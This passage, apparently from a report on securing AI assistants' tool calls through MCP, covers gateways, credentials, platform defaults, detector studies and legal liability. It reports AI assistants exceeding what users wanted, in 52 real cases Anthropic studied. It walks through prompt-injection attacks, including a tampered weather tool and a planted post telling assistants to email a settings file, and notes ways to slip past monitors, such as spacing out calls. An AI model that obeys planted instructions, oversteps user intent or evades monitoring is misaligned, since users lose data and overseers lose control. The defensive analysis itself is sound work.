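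| | Platform connects to a remote tool | Customer's program runs the tool and returns the result | Open-weight model runs locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Visible | Visible, as the program passes them on | Not visible |
| The call that the model writes | Visible | Visible | Not visible |
| The tool's reply | Visible | Visible, as the program reports it | Not visible |
| What the tool does with the data afterwards | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
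| What the platform can stop | A connection, a tool or a single call | The model's reply, including any call in it, or the customer's access to the model | Nothing |

OpenAI's Responses API, through which developers build on the company's models, can fetch the tool list from a remote server, send the call and pass the server's answer to the model. Anthropic's *MCP connector* describes a similar feature for Claude. That feature can't connect directly to local servers that use STDIO, so the customer's own program has to run those.

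In the weather example, the host ran the file-reading tool on the user's machine. A platform could have withheld the model's reply containing the stolen file, but it couldn't have stopped a malicious program on that machine from opening the file directly.

### One tool call through a gateway

A gateway gives deployers similar control over tools, whichever company's model they use. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe a design that routes all traffic between assistants and tool servers through one gateway. They work for Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace, which sell security or compliance products, and they give no benchmarks. Song and colleagues also suggest a gateway, to protect users who don't know the risks or have stopped reading warnings.

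Suppose the victim of the weather tool worked for a company that routed calls to both the weather tool and the file-reading tool through such a gateway.

| Step | What the gateway does | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the caller | Confirms which user and which assistant sent the call | No, both were genuine |
| 2. Check the approved list | Looks up the tool and compares its description with the approved one | Yes, but not if the list contains only names |
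| 3. Narrow the scope | Attaches a token that permits only what the task needs | Yes, if the file-reading tool's token excluded the private file |
| 4. Validate the arguments | Applies rules to the inputs, such as a maximum length for a city's name | Probably, unless the stolen text was short |
| 5. Limit the rate | Refuses calls above a set number | No, one call to each tool was enough |
| 6. Log the call | Records the caller, tool, inputs and reply | No, but the log would show what was in the file |
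| 7. Revoke access | Cancels the token or blocks the tool | Not the first theft, only later ones |

The gateway has to make the comparison in step 2 when the server sends its tool list, before the model reads it. If the gateway waits until the model calls a tool, a poisoned description may already have changed how the model uses other tools. Kale adds that because the July revision removed sessions from the protocol, a gateway also has to inspect every request, not just the start of a session.

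Customers should list the tools an assistant may use rather than the ones it may not. GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, according to Errico and colleagues. A list of forbidden tools doesn't cover a dangerous tool that the developer adds later, and a spelling mistake can make it fail. The Messages API, which contains Anthropic's connector, shows the customer no error when a setting names a tool that doesn't exist, so someone who misspelled "delete_repository" in a list of forbidden tools would leave that tool switched on. The same mistake in an approved list would switch off a useful tool, which people would soon notice.

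Argument checks work best on tools with a narrow purpose. Errico and colleagues contrast a database tool that accepts any command with one that returns the revenue for a given month. A gateway can easily check that an input is a month, but it can hardly determine whether an arbitrary database command is appropriate.

Rate limits are more useful against bulk theft. At 60 calls an hour and one record per call, copying a database of 5,000 records would take about 83 hours, which gives someone time to notice. If a single call can return the whole table, the limit won't prevent the theft, so the gateway should also cap the amount of data returned.

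Revocation is most valuable when one decision cuts off a bad tool for everybody. A platform that makes the connections itself could block a server's address for all its customers, and OpenAI asks people to report malicious servers to its security team. The block wouldn't reach customers who run the tool themselves. A customer who disables a bad tool in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, also has to end any sessions already running because, according to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, sessions keep the tool settings they started with.

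### Tokens, identities and stolen keys

An attacker with a stolen credential passes authentication as its owner. Short lifetimes reduce the damage. If a credential is stolen at a random point in its lifetime, a one-hour token will work for another 30 minutes on average, and a one-year key for another six months. If the company takes two days to discover the theft, the token will have expired by then, but the key will probably still work.

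An assistant that needs a new token every hour must have a longer-lived credential to obtain it, and a thief who steals that credential can obtain new tokens too. The credential is safer in a vault, a protected store that the assistant and its tools can't read. OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes vaults that match each credential to a server's address, but they work only when OpenAI makes the connection. If a customer uses a local STDIO server, other code in the same environment can read the server's credentials.

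A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen token before it expires, but the narrowest scope available may still be too broad. In OpenAI's older connectors, which it is phasing out, the Outlook tools read messages with the "Mail.Read" permission. The Gmail tools also only search and read messages, but they require "gmail.modify", which would let a thief with the token change the mailbox.

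Each assistant also needs its own identity. Errico and colleagues point out that when a company's employees all share one token, every action appears in the logs under the same name, and replacing the token means changing everyone's settings. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a unique ID for each agent, which serves as its digital signature. With separate IDs, a company can cut off one compromised assistant and leave the others working.

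Many tool servers fall well short of these standards. Most of the live servers in Zhou and colleagues' study had no login or relied on a fixed key or token. Kale cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April 2026. Both findings measure exposure, not the number of stolen credentials.

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that connects applications to model APIs, and four other AI packages within twelve days, according to Aviatrix's *Validated Containment Architecture for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. They used trusted update channels to steal credentials from development environments. Aviatrix says that its firewall protected customers who blocked all unapproved outgoing connections, but it sells that firewall and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

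Platforms have three further ways to limit the misuse of keys and accounts:

- Leaked-key detection searches public code and other exposed places for credentials, which is easiest when a platform's keys have a recognisable format. The platform can then cancel a leaked key, although this also stops every legitimate program that uses it. Errico and colleagues want gateways to search tool traffic for secrets too. That would have caught the weather attack only if the private file contained something that looked like a key.
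- Spending limits cap the bill when a thief or a runaway agent uses a company's account, a danger that the Coalition for Secure AI lists as "denial of wallet". With a limit of $200 a day, two days of misuse would cost at most $400. But an attacker can use up the limit on purpose to stop the service, so a separate limit for each assistant is better than one for the whole company.
- Customer verification establishes who opened an account, which makes it harder for someone the platform has banned to return under another name. It wouldn't have identified the weather tool's developer, who didn't need an account with the model platform.

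### Which controls are on by default

In OpenAI's Responses API, every call to an MCP tool requires approval unless the customer switches approval off. The approval request goes to the customer's application, whose developer decides whether a person sees it. OpenAI's introductory example switches approval off. That is reasonable for the public documentation server in the example, but developers may copy the setting along with the code.

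Anthropic's defaults differ between products. Managed Agents asks for approval before MCP calls, so a tool that a developer adds to a server can't run unnoticed. The agent's built-in tools, which include a command line, run without asking. The Messages API documentation describes no approval step. Both products turn on all of a server's tools unless the customer says otherwise, but for Managed Agents, Anthropic's *MCP connector* guide shows how to keep new tools off until someone has reviewed them.

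The Messages API also has a feature, still in beta, that would have blocked the weather tool's new description. A customer can save a server's tool list and send that copy with each request, so the API doesn't fetch a new one. OpenAI's API reuses a tool list while the list remains in the conversation, but a new conversation would pick up the changed description.

Managed Agents offers an optional check in which Anthropic's server runs the calls it considers safe, denies those it considers high-risk, and refers the rest to the customer. The customer's program can't override a denial. When inferring what the customer wants, the server ignores web pages and tool outputs but treats everything in a user message as the customer's intention. If an application passes on strangers' messages as user messages, those messages could therefore get a dangerous call approved.

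Google puts its controls in a gateway. Agents, servers and tools must be in Google Cloud's registry before an agent can connect to them. According to Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, the gateway authenticates each agent, decodes its MCP calls and applies the company's policies. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* advertises "default-on, identity-centric security" at the gateway, but the gateway handles only the agents that a customer has set up to use it. A Google training exercise tests the policies in a dry run before enforcing them. This is a sensible way to find rules that would block useful work, provided the customer later turns on enforcement.

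Google Cloud has also made all its services available through MCP by default, but often leaves restrictions to the customer. For example, a customer can apply a policy that blocks every tool not marked as read-only, and Google Cloud points out that the policy works regardless of the model's output. The mark is trustworthy on Google's own servers because Google writes it, but on a third-party server the tool's developer writes it, and a dishonest developer can mark anything as read-only.

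Microsoft's *NSA MCP Alignment* (2026) describes the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has the strictest default permissions. An unknown agent has no tool access and no call budget until someone grants them. These limits apply only if a customer installs the toolkit. Microsoft judges that the toolkit covers eight of the eleven themes in the NSA's guidance and partly covers the other three, which include leaked tokens and unapproved servers. It based this judgment on its own code and documents, not on a test of the toolkit in use.

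| Product | On by default | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Approval of each MCP call | Approved list of tools |
| Anthropic, Messages API | All of a server's tools | Approved list; saved tool list (beta) |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | Approval of MCP calls; all of a server's tools | Approved list; automatic check |
| Google Cloud, Agent Gateway | Identity checks for agents that use the gateway | Sending agents through the gateway; read-only policy |
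| Microsoft, Agent Governance Toolkit | No access for unknown agents | Installing the toolkit |

### Testing written rules

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested declarative rules that a gateway could apply. Each rule states what is forbidden, and a separate program, called a solver, works out whether a tool or call breaks it. For example, a rule can deny any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and an auditor can see which rule caused it.

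ToolGuardian first decides whether to admit a tool. The researchers tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, which they derived from real open-source tools by adding harmful code and leaving the descriptions unchanged. They gave the rules more evidence at each stage:

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools admitted with restrictions |
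|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Plus a record of the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus the tool's effects in a trial run | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Descriptions alone did not help tell malicious tools from harmless ones. The third stage gave the best result, with 14 of 16 decisions correct (88%). Source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also led the rules to reject two harmless ones. One of these controls a computer's terminal. It can run programs and capture the screen, which is dangerous but is also why someone would install it.

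The rules did not admit any harmless tool without restrictions at any stage, not even a simple weather lookup. If a company restricts every tool, people can no longer tell from a restriction that a particular tool is risky.

False rejections would be a bigger problem in a real catalogue, where most tools are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tools were malicious. At the final stage's rates, the rules would reject about 9 of the 10, along with nearly 250 harmless tools. Without the source-code stage, the rules rejected none of the eight harmless tools in the test, but with so few tools, the true rate could be as high as 37%. The harmless tools tested were also unusually powerful, so the rules might reject a smaller share of those in a typical catalogue.

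ToolGuardian then checks individual calls against the user's task. The researchers note that network access is appropriate for a weather query but unsafe after an agent has read sensitive local data. This is almost exactly what happens in the weather-tool attack. They wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several steps. In one, an agent retrieves database records and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is harmless on its own, but together they would send the records to an outside service, so the rules block the update.

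The rules classified all 20 scenarios correctly, as did a conventional program and a language model with full instructions. The researchers designed the rules and the scenarios together, which weakens this evidence.

Without its rules about combinations, the conventional program still judged every single call correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step tasks, so a gateway that examines each call separately would miss many attacks like the weather tool's. With shorter instructions, the language model got 15 of 20 right, so handing the decisions to a language model doesn't remove the need for detailed rules. Running the solver took negligible time, and most of the work was in writing the rules and their exceptions.

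### What a gateway misses

A local tool can bypass the gateway because a host that starts a STDIO server communicates with it inside the same machine. Errico and colleagues recommend that companies ban local servers except for a few approved ones, but employees who find the ban inconvenient may install unapproved ones anyway. In OpenAI's hosted environments, customers can run a STDIO server only with unrestricted network access, so the platform can't apply its own network limits to the kind of server that most needs them.

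An attacker also doesn't need to steal credentials if they can get the assistant to misuse its own. OpenAI gives the example of a web page with instructions for the model to look up a customer and put the customer's email address in a link. Opening the link reveals the address to the attacker. The assistant's credentials are all valid, and a read-only rule wouldn't stop the attack because the assistant only reads data.

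OpenAI's solution is to split the work into two requests. The first can search the web but has no access to customer records, and the second receives the useful facts from the first and can search the records but not the web. The same separation would have stopped the weather tool, because no single request could both read the file and get a forecast. Separation doesn't suit tasks that must send private data out, such as emailing an invoice. Those tasks still need a rule or a person to check the recipient.

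Finally, a gateway slows every call slightly and concentrates risk, because a fault in it can affect the whole company. The deployer has to decide whether calls should continue when the gateway fails. Letting them through unchecked gives attackers a reason to crash it, while blocking them leaves every assistant without its tools. Errico and colleagues recommend running spare copies, which makes outages less frequent but costs more.

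Spare copies of a gateway don't help if an attacker controls its software. A gateway may hold the credentials for every tool behind it, so one compromise can expose all of them. The LiteLLM attack arrived as an ordinary update. Deployers should therefore pin the gateway to a specific version and review its updates at least as carefully as those of the tools it controls.

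## What anomaly monitoring can detect

Anomaly monitoring looks for calls that differ from the usual pattern, so it can detect attacks that nobody anticipated when writing the gateway's rules. The weather tool is a good candidate for this kind of monitoring because its requests contained a city name for six weeks before one contained a file.

### What the logs have to record

A monitor needs to know who made each call, which tool it went to, what the inputs were, what data the tool touched and which calls came before it. For the weather tool, the entries might look like this (the details are invented):

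| Field | Ordinary request | During the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The user's assistant | The user's assistant |
| Tool | Weather tool, approved description | Weather tool, changed description |
| Inputs | "New York" | "New York" and 4,000 characters of other text |
| Data touched | None | A private file |
| Order of calls | Weather tool only | File-reading tool, then weather tool |

Everything changed except the caller, so a monitor that checked only identities would have found nothing.

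An agent leaves these traces in two places. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the company that serves the model logs each request, and the organisation that deploys the agent logs what the tools do. Gaire and colleagues recommend audit trails that make every tool call verifiable. This is hard because the log of a call mostly contains what the tool reported about itself.

*Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes test servers whose descriptions and outputs stay harmless while their code acts maliciously on the network. A monitor can detect this only from network records or system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a connection. Whoever runs the tool's machine can record these, and for a remote server that is the developer.

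### From a baseline to an alert

A baseline is a description of normal behaviour, built from past calls. Six weeks of records might show that the weather tool's inputs have 4 to 30 characters, that each question leads to one call, and that no file access comes before it. The monitor compares new calls with this baseline in one or more of these ways:

- Rules set fixed conditions, such as an alert for any weather request longer than 100 characters. They are fast and easy to explain, but they miss whatever their author didn't foresee.
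- Statistical models combine many measurements into one score. They can pick up a suspicious combination that nobody wrote a rule for, but most need examples of attacks to learn from.
- Language-model reviewers read the user's request and the agent's calls, and judge whether the user asked for this. They cope best with meaning, but they are slower and can misjudge what the user intended.

New tools are a problem for all three because they have no history. *MCPShield* (2026), which judges servers by their behaviour over time, includes test servers that turn malicious after 5 to 15 calls. An attacker who waits six weeks gains more users but also gives the monitor a much better baseline. If a company starts monitoring after a tool has turned malicious, the malicious behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

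Ordinary agent work also varies widely. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,047 recorded laboratory sessions, some with tampered copies of 31 real MCP servers. On the most useful system-call measurements, the typical malicious session looked the same as the typical harmless one. The two groups differed only in roughly the top tenth of sessions.

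### Harmless tools that leak data together

Each tool call in an attack can look normal on its own. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant for the latest social-media posts about a conference. One post contains an instruction for AI assistants to read a local settings file and email it to an address "for a security audit". The assistant fetches the posts, reads the file, which contains API keys, and sends the email. None of the three tools is malicious, and the attacker did not need to get a malicious tool accepted by a registry.

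To find out how common the necessary tools are, the researchers collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers and looked for ones that can bring in outside text, read private data, or send data out. A language model and human reviewers picked 5,666 candidates from the tools' descriptions. The researchers ran these and confirmed 1,062 (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2%). The true number may be higher because many servers needed accounts or software that the researchers couldn't set up.

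Of the 1,062 tools, 98% could do only one of the three things, and two could do all three. Reviewing tools one at a time will therefore reveal very few that can leak data on their own, although a user may have all three kinds installed.

The researchers then built ten chains of three tools and tried each one ten times in Cursor, with approval requests switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that always failed combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, which were so unrelated that the model didn't connect them. In a separate test of one chain, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while most succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

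Zhao, Hou and colleagues recommend auditing sequences of calls across tools. This should help, but a sequence that could be an attack is often innocent. For example, a request to look up a hotel, check a travel budget and email a colleague produces a web fetch, a file read and a message. The monitor has to determine whether the user wanted the message and whether it includes the file's contents.

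Remembering earlier steps helps a detector most in long sessions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares detectors with and without memory on faults rather than attacks. The detector with memory led by 40 percentage points when the agent took nine or more steps after the fault began, but by only 9 points when it took three or fewer, and a data theft can be finished in two.

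### ChainWatch

Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose a monitor designed for such sequences. It would work like this:

1. A proxy between the host application and the tool servers sees every call and every reply.
2. It turns each call into 20 numbers. These describe the kind of action, how sensitive the inputs are, where the data came from, the timing, and warning signs in the reply, such as hidden instructions or a changed tool definition.
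3. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, assigns the call to one of six stages of an attack: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) and exfiltration (sending data out).
4. Five rules examine the last ten calls. One of them looks for a late-stage call that reads data, followed within five calls by one that sends the data over the network.
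5. That rule and one other block the call. The remaining three only warn a person.

The rule in step 4 fits the weather tool almost exactly, provided the model assigns the file read to a late enough stage.

ChainWatch is an untested design, however, and Narayan and colleagues report no measurements of its detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. They explain that no existing collection of labelled sessions would allow a proper test. Instead, they traced five attack scenarios through the design on paper, using values they chose themselves.

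In the WhatsApp rug pull trace, the paper reports a critical alert. But the only rule that applies is the one about sudden jumps between stages, and under the paper's own design that rule produces a warning, so the messages would have gone out while someone was still reading the warning.

An attacker could also evade the blocking rule by having the assistant make six harmless calls between reading the file and sending it. Narayan and colleagues assume that attackers don't know the settings, which is less realistic if many companies use the same defaults. They acknowledge that the rule about sensitive data crossing several servers could flag legitimate business work.

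### Detectors with test results

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors that read the inputs and outputs of MCP calls. On the main set of 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacks, the best-ranked detector caught 92.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. On another set, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same type of detector caught only 64.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27.4% of harmless sessions.

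Detection rates also varied with the kind of attack. A related detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's inputs and its output, but only 37% of those that changed the inputs alone. Replacing one file name with another, for example, is hard to detect because it changes so little.

Zavrak also found a flaw in how researchers often test such systems. If the same tasks appear in both the training and test data, a detector can learn to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. This overlap raised one detector's score from 0.64 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deployers shown a high detection rate should ask whether the test used tasks that were not in the training data.

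King and colleagues, five of whom work at Amazon Web Services, used the same scale to compare ten detectors and the default rules of Falco, an open-source monitor for Linux computers. Falco's rules scored 0.57, barely better than chance. The best of the trained detectors, using only system calls, scored 0.92 on families of attack it had not been trained on.

Whether system calls improve detection depends on the attack. When a tampered tool read a credential and quietly wrote it to a log, detectors that saw only the conversation and the tool descriptions averaged 0.59, compared with 0.98 with system calls. For attacks that manipulated retrieved text, detectors averaged 0.91 with the conversation and 0.70 with system calls. A deployer therefore needs both records, but a model platform normally has only the conversation.

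A high score on this scale doesn't guarantee few false alarms. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that broad monitors of files and system calls detected most or all attack operations but also flagged normal activity. No detector in that comparison combined wide coverage with few false alarms.

All of these were laboratory tests. Anthropic tried its language-model reviewer, the automatic check in Claude Code, on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. A fast first pass flagged 8.5% of them, and a slower second pass over the flagged calls reduced false alarms to 0.4%. To measure misses, the company used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

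| Detector and test | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, main set | 92.7% | 7.1% of sessions | After the session |
| Zavrak, harder set | 64.3% | 27.4% of sessions | After the session |
| Anthropic, real oversteps | 83% | 0.4% of calls | Before the action |
| Anthropic, artificial leaks | 94.3% | 0.4% of calls | Before the action |

With only 52 real oversteps, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. AI company staff are also not typical users, so the false-alarm rate could differ elsewhere.

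A company that serves a model can also monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it works. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The monitor is meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, so its results don't show whether activations reveal a poisoned tool.

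### Why most alerts are false

Because attacks are rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a platform handles 10 million tool calls a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day, it would produce about 95 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
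- Share of alerts that are true: 95 / 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

If each alert took five minutes to check, the platform would need about 105 people working eight hours a day. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. At Anthropic's measured rate of 0.4%, the platform would get about 40,000 false alerts a day.

Grouping the alerts can change this a lot. Suppose the calls belong to 500,000 sessions of 20 calls each, and each attack needs two malicious calls, so 50 sessions are malicious. Suppose also that the platform's customers use 20,000 tools with 500 calls each, and that a single tool is behind all 100 malicious calls.

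| What triggers an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged call | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| A session with at least one flagged call | 50 | 9,900 | 0.5% |
| A session with at least two flagged calls | 45 | 93 | 33% |
| A tool with at least ten flagged calls in a day | 1 | Almost none | Almost 100% |

Grouping alerts by session doesn't help on its own, because a session of 20 calls has 20 chances of a false alarm. Requiring two flagged calls in a session removes 99% of the false alerts and misses five of the 50 attacks. Grouping by tool works best here, because a harmless tool would get one false alarm every two days, while the malicious tool gets 95 alerts in a day.

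These results assume that false alarms are independent, but they often aren't, because one unusual but legitimate task can trigger several. Some tools are also called more often than others. A tool with a million calls a day would have 1,000 false alarms, so the threshold has to depend on each tool's usual rate. If the attacker spread the 100 calls over 100 tools, no tool would reach ten flagged calls, and grouping by tool would miss the attack.

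Whether a platform should block flagged calls automatically depends on how much a wrong block costs compared with the damage a malicious call would do. Blocking every flagged call in the example stops about 105 harmless calls for each malicious one. If a wrong block costs a user €0.10 in lost time, blocking is worthwhile when a malicious call would do more than about €10.50 of damage. Anthropic reduces the disruption from wrong blocks by returning the refusal to Claude, which can then look for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system refers the decision to a person, or ends the task if nobody is available.

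The same evidence would be a poor basis for suspending accounts or removing tools. A wrong suspension can stop a whole business, so a platform should take either step only after grouping the alerts and having a person check the result.

A platform also needs to measure how often its monitoring is wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for business use, warns that the share of calls a system blocks is not its error rate. To find the error rate, someone has to check a sample of calls, including ones the system allowed.

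### What only a platform can see

If a small company's assistant reads a file before asking for the weather, the company sees one odd event. A platform might see the same change on one morning in the assistants of 300 customers who all use the same tool. That is much stronger evidence, because 300 unrelated users are unlikely to have changed their habits together. No deployer can make this comparison with only its own records.

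A legitimate update can cause the same pattern. If the weather tool gained a feature that reads the user's calendar, many assistants would start opening calendars on the day of the release. The platform can check whether the developer announced the change and whether the tool has a plausible use for the new data. It could also delay the new version for everyone while a person reviews it, which takes one decision instead of 300.

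This monitoring does not cover customers who run both the tools and an open-weight model themselves. Companies could in principle train a shared detector without pooling their data, which Zavrak suggests as future work. They could also exchange fingerprints of tool descriptions, which would reveal changes to a tool's description but not to its code.

### Abuse that platforms have caught

Model platforms already monitor for customers who use their models to commit crimes. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used MCP to analyse data from password-stealing software and build profiles of the victims. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March, chosen because it had enough detail about them. It also published some of the results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches,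 where other defenders could use them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes the case of a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude to build malware and run phishing campaigns. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted. In this and the other cases, the company disrupted the activity, improved its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

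In another case, criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters stole AI API keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Three weeks isn't a precise detection time, because Anthropic may have noticed before the key stopped working, or the thieves may have moved on. But it is very long compared with the attacks themselves. In one intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

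These cases are weak evidence that platforms can catch malicious *tools*. A criminal customer has an account with a long history of suspicious requests, but the weather tool's developer had no account with the platform, and the assistant that sent him the file belonged to an innocent customer. Threat reports also describe only the abuse that a platform found, so they can't show how much it missed.

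### Privacy and wrongful suspension

Monitoring works better when the monitor can read what people send, which may include medical letters, source code or a company's unpublished accounts. Zavrak found that one type of detector scored 0.92 when it could read the text, but 0.64 when it had only the names of the tools, the length of the replies and a fingerprint of the inputs.

The loss may be smaller with other records. One of King and colleagues' detectors used 86 measurements, such as how many files a session opened and how many addresses it contacted, but no file names or text. It scored 0.85 on unfamiliar families of attack. The two studies used different attacks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest a monitor could calculate such measurements and then discard the content.

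*Signals in the Noise* reports that enterprise customers of some model companies can switch off the logging of inputs and outputs entirely. The platform could still check a call as it passes through, if the customer's contract allows it, but it couldn't find out afterwards what a malicious tool had taken. The customer therefore has to keep those records. The company Gusto, for instance, sends its MCP traffic through its own proxy, which inspects prompts, according to Anthropic.

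Stored logs are also a risk, because a complete log of the weather theft would contain a second copy of the stolen file. *Persona Guardrail* keeps raw prompts and responses out of its routine metrics. A platform could similarly store content only for calls that trigger an alert, keep it for a limited time and allow few staff to read it.

Platforms also suspend people by mistake. Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals against bans from July to December 2025, of which 1,700 (3.3%) succeeded. That percentage isn't the share of bans that were wrong, because some innocent people never appeal and the company reviews its own decisions. The figures cover bans for all kinds of reasons, not only security.

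The risk of suspending an innocent customer is greater with malicious tools, because the victim's account is the one that looks suspicious. The platform sees a customer's assistant read a private file and send it to a stranger. An employee stealing from an employer could produce the same activity. Suspending the customer would be unfair and would not stop the tool from stealing from everyone else who uses it. The platform should block the tool and keep the account open.

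### Does the ability to monitor create a duty?

The argument for a duty to warn is that the platform may know about a theft when the victims don't. The weather tool's victims got correct forecasts and had no way to discover the theft. If the platform has found the pattern and doesn't tell them, they won't replace the passwords in the file. A warning would take the platform very little effort. Under Thompson's test, which is based on what people contributed and what they knew, staying silent would be hard to defend. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, saying it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". Publishing a report is different from warning the people affected, but a platform that has identified 20 targets can contact them.

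However, holding platforms responsible for what they can detect might encourage them to monitor less. If every alert created an obligation, a platform could avoid it by keeping fewer logs, and a platform that monitors a lot would carry more legal risk than a careless competitor. The duty would also conflict with promises of confidentiality, and might give platforms a reason to read far more of their customers' data than they need.

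False alerts also make a broad duty impractical. In the illustrative example, a platform that notified customers of every flagged call would send about 10,000 false alerts a day. Customers would soon ignore the alerts, as they ignore permission prompts.

Most of these objections are much weaker if the duty begins when the platform has confirmed that a tool is malicious, rather than at the first alert. The platform should then block the tool wherever it can and tell the customers who used it. The notice should include the dates and the kinds of data at risk, so that customers can check their own logs. A platform that doesn't retain content can still send a useful notice if it keeps a list of which customers connected to which tools. The next section covers legal deadlines for these notices.

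This would still leave platforms with a reason not to investigate, so they also need a minimum duty to do so. For tools in its own directory and connections it makes itself, a platform can reasonably be expected to compare descriptions, count unusual calls for each tool and investigate sudden changes across many customers. None of this requires staff to read everyone's files. Where the customer runs the tools, the platform sees less and has less power to intervene, so the deployer should do most of the monitoring. A small deployer may not be able to monitor well, so it is even more important that the platform passes on what it knows.

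## Who must answer and pay after an incident

After a platform blocks the weather tool and warns its victims, the victims still have to replace their passwords, and their bank accounts may have been emptied. The duty to prevent harm is separate from the liability to pay for it. A careless host maker owes no compensation if no attack occurs, or if the law doesn't cover the kind of loss the victim suffered. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution.

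### Proving what caused the loss

Courts usually begin by asking whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct. For the weather tool, this test rules out few possible defendants, because the theft of the file needed a changed description, a model that followed it, a host that let the request through and, if the host asked, a user who approved it. Courts therefore also ask whether each defendant could have foreseen the harm, and whether a later act by someone else, such as a crime, should relieve the defendant of liability.

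Missing safeguards are harder to judge, because the victim has to show that the safeguard would have worked. In an ordinary American civil case, the victim has to show that it more likely than not would have. The scanner AI-Infra-Guard missed most of the test servers with poisoned descriptions, so a registry that never ran it could argue that the scanner would probably have missed the weather tool too. A host maker that never asked for the user's approval could argue that the user would probably have clicked "allow", as most of Anthropic's testers did.

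This standard can protect parties from liability when they omit useful but imperfect checks. Suppose 1,000 people each lose €1,000 to attacks, 40% of which the omitted check would have stopped. The check would have saved about €400,000, but no single victim can prove that it would probably have prevented their loss.

The victim also rarely has the evidence. A model may respond differently to the same text a second time, so repeating the attack doesn't prove what happened the first time. The host maker or the platform may hold the logs, while the user has only the correct forecast that the tool returned.

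### What the EU's product liability rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. The law firm Covington (2025, since updated) reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, and that eight other countries had published bills. A&O Shearman's *Germany* says the German law is planned to take effect on 9 December.

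A host application released in 2025 remains under the old rules until an update changes it substantially, when the law treats it as a new product. An update that lets a chat application run third-party tools for the first time might count as a substantial change if it makes the product more dangerous and the maker did not foresee the change in its risk assessment.

The directive's main limitation for AI tools is the type of damage it covers. It applies to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, a data leak, a privacy violation or a purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability. The weather tool's victim therefore can't claim under the directive for the stolen file. If the tool had deleted the user's holiday photos, the user could claim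 the cost of recovering them, unless the photos were also used for work.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rules with a 13 October warning from the American bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The directive will make a company that sells an agent under its own brand in the EU liable for injuries and destroyed private data, but not for lost money.

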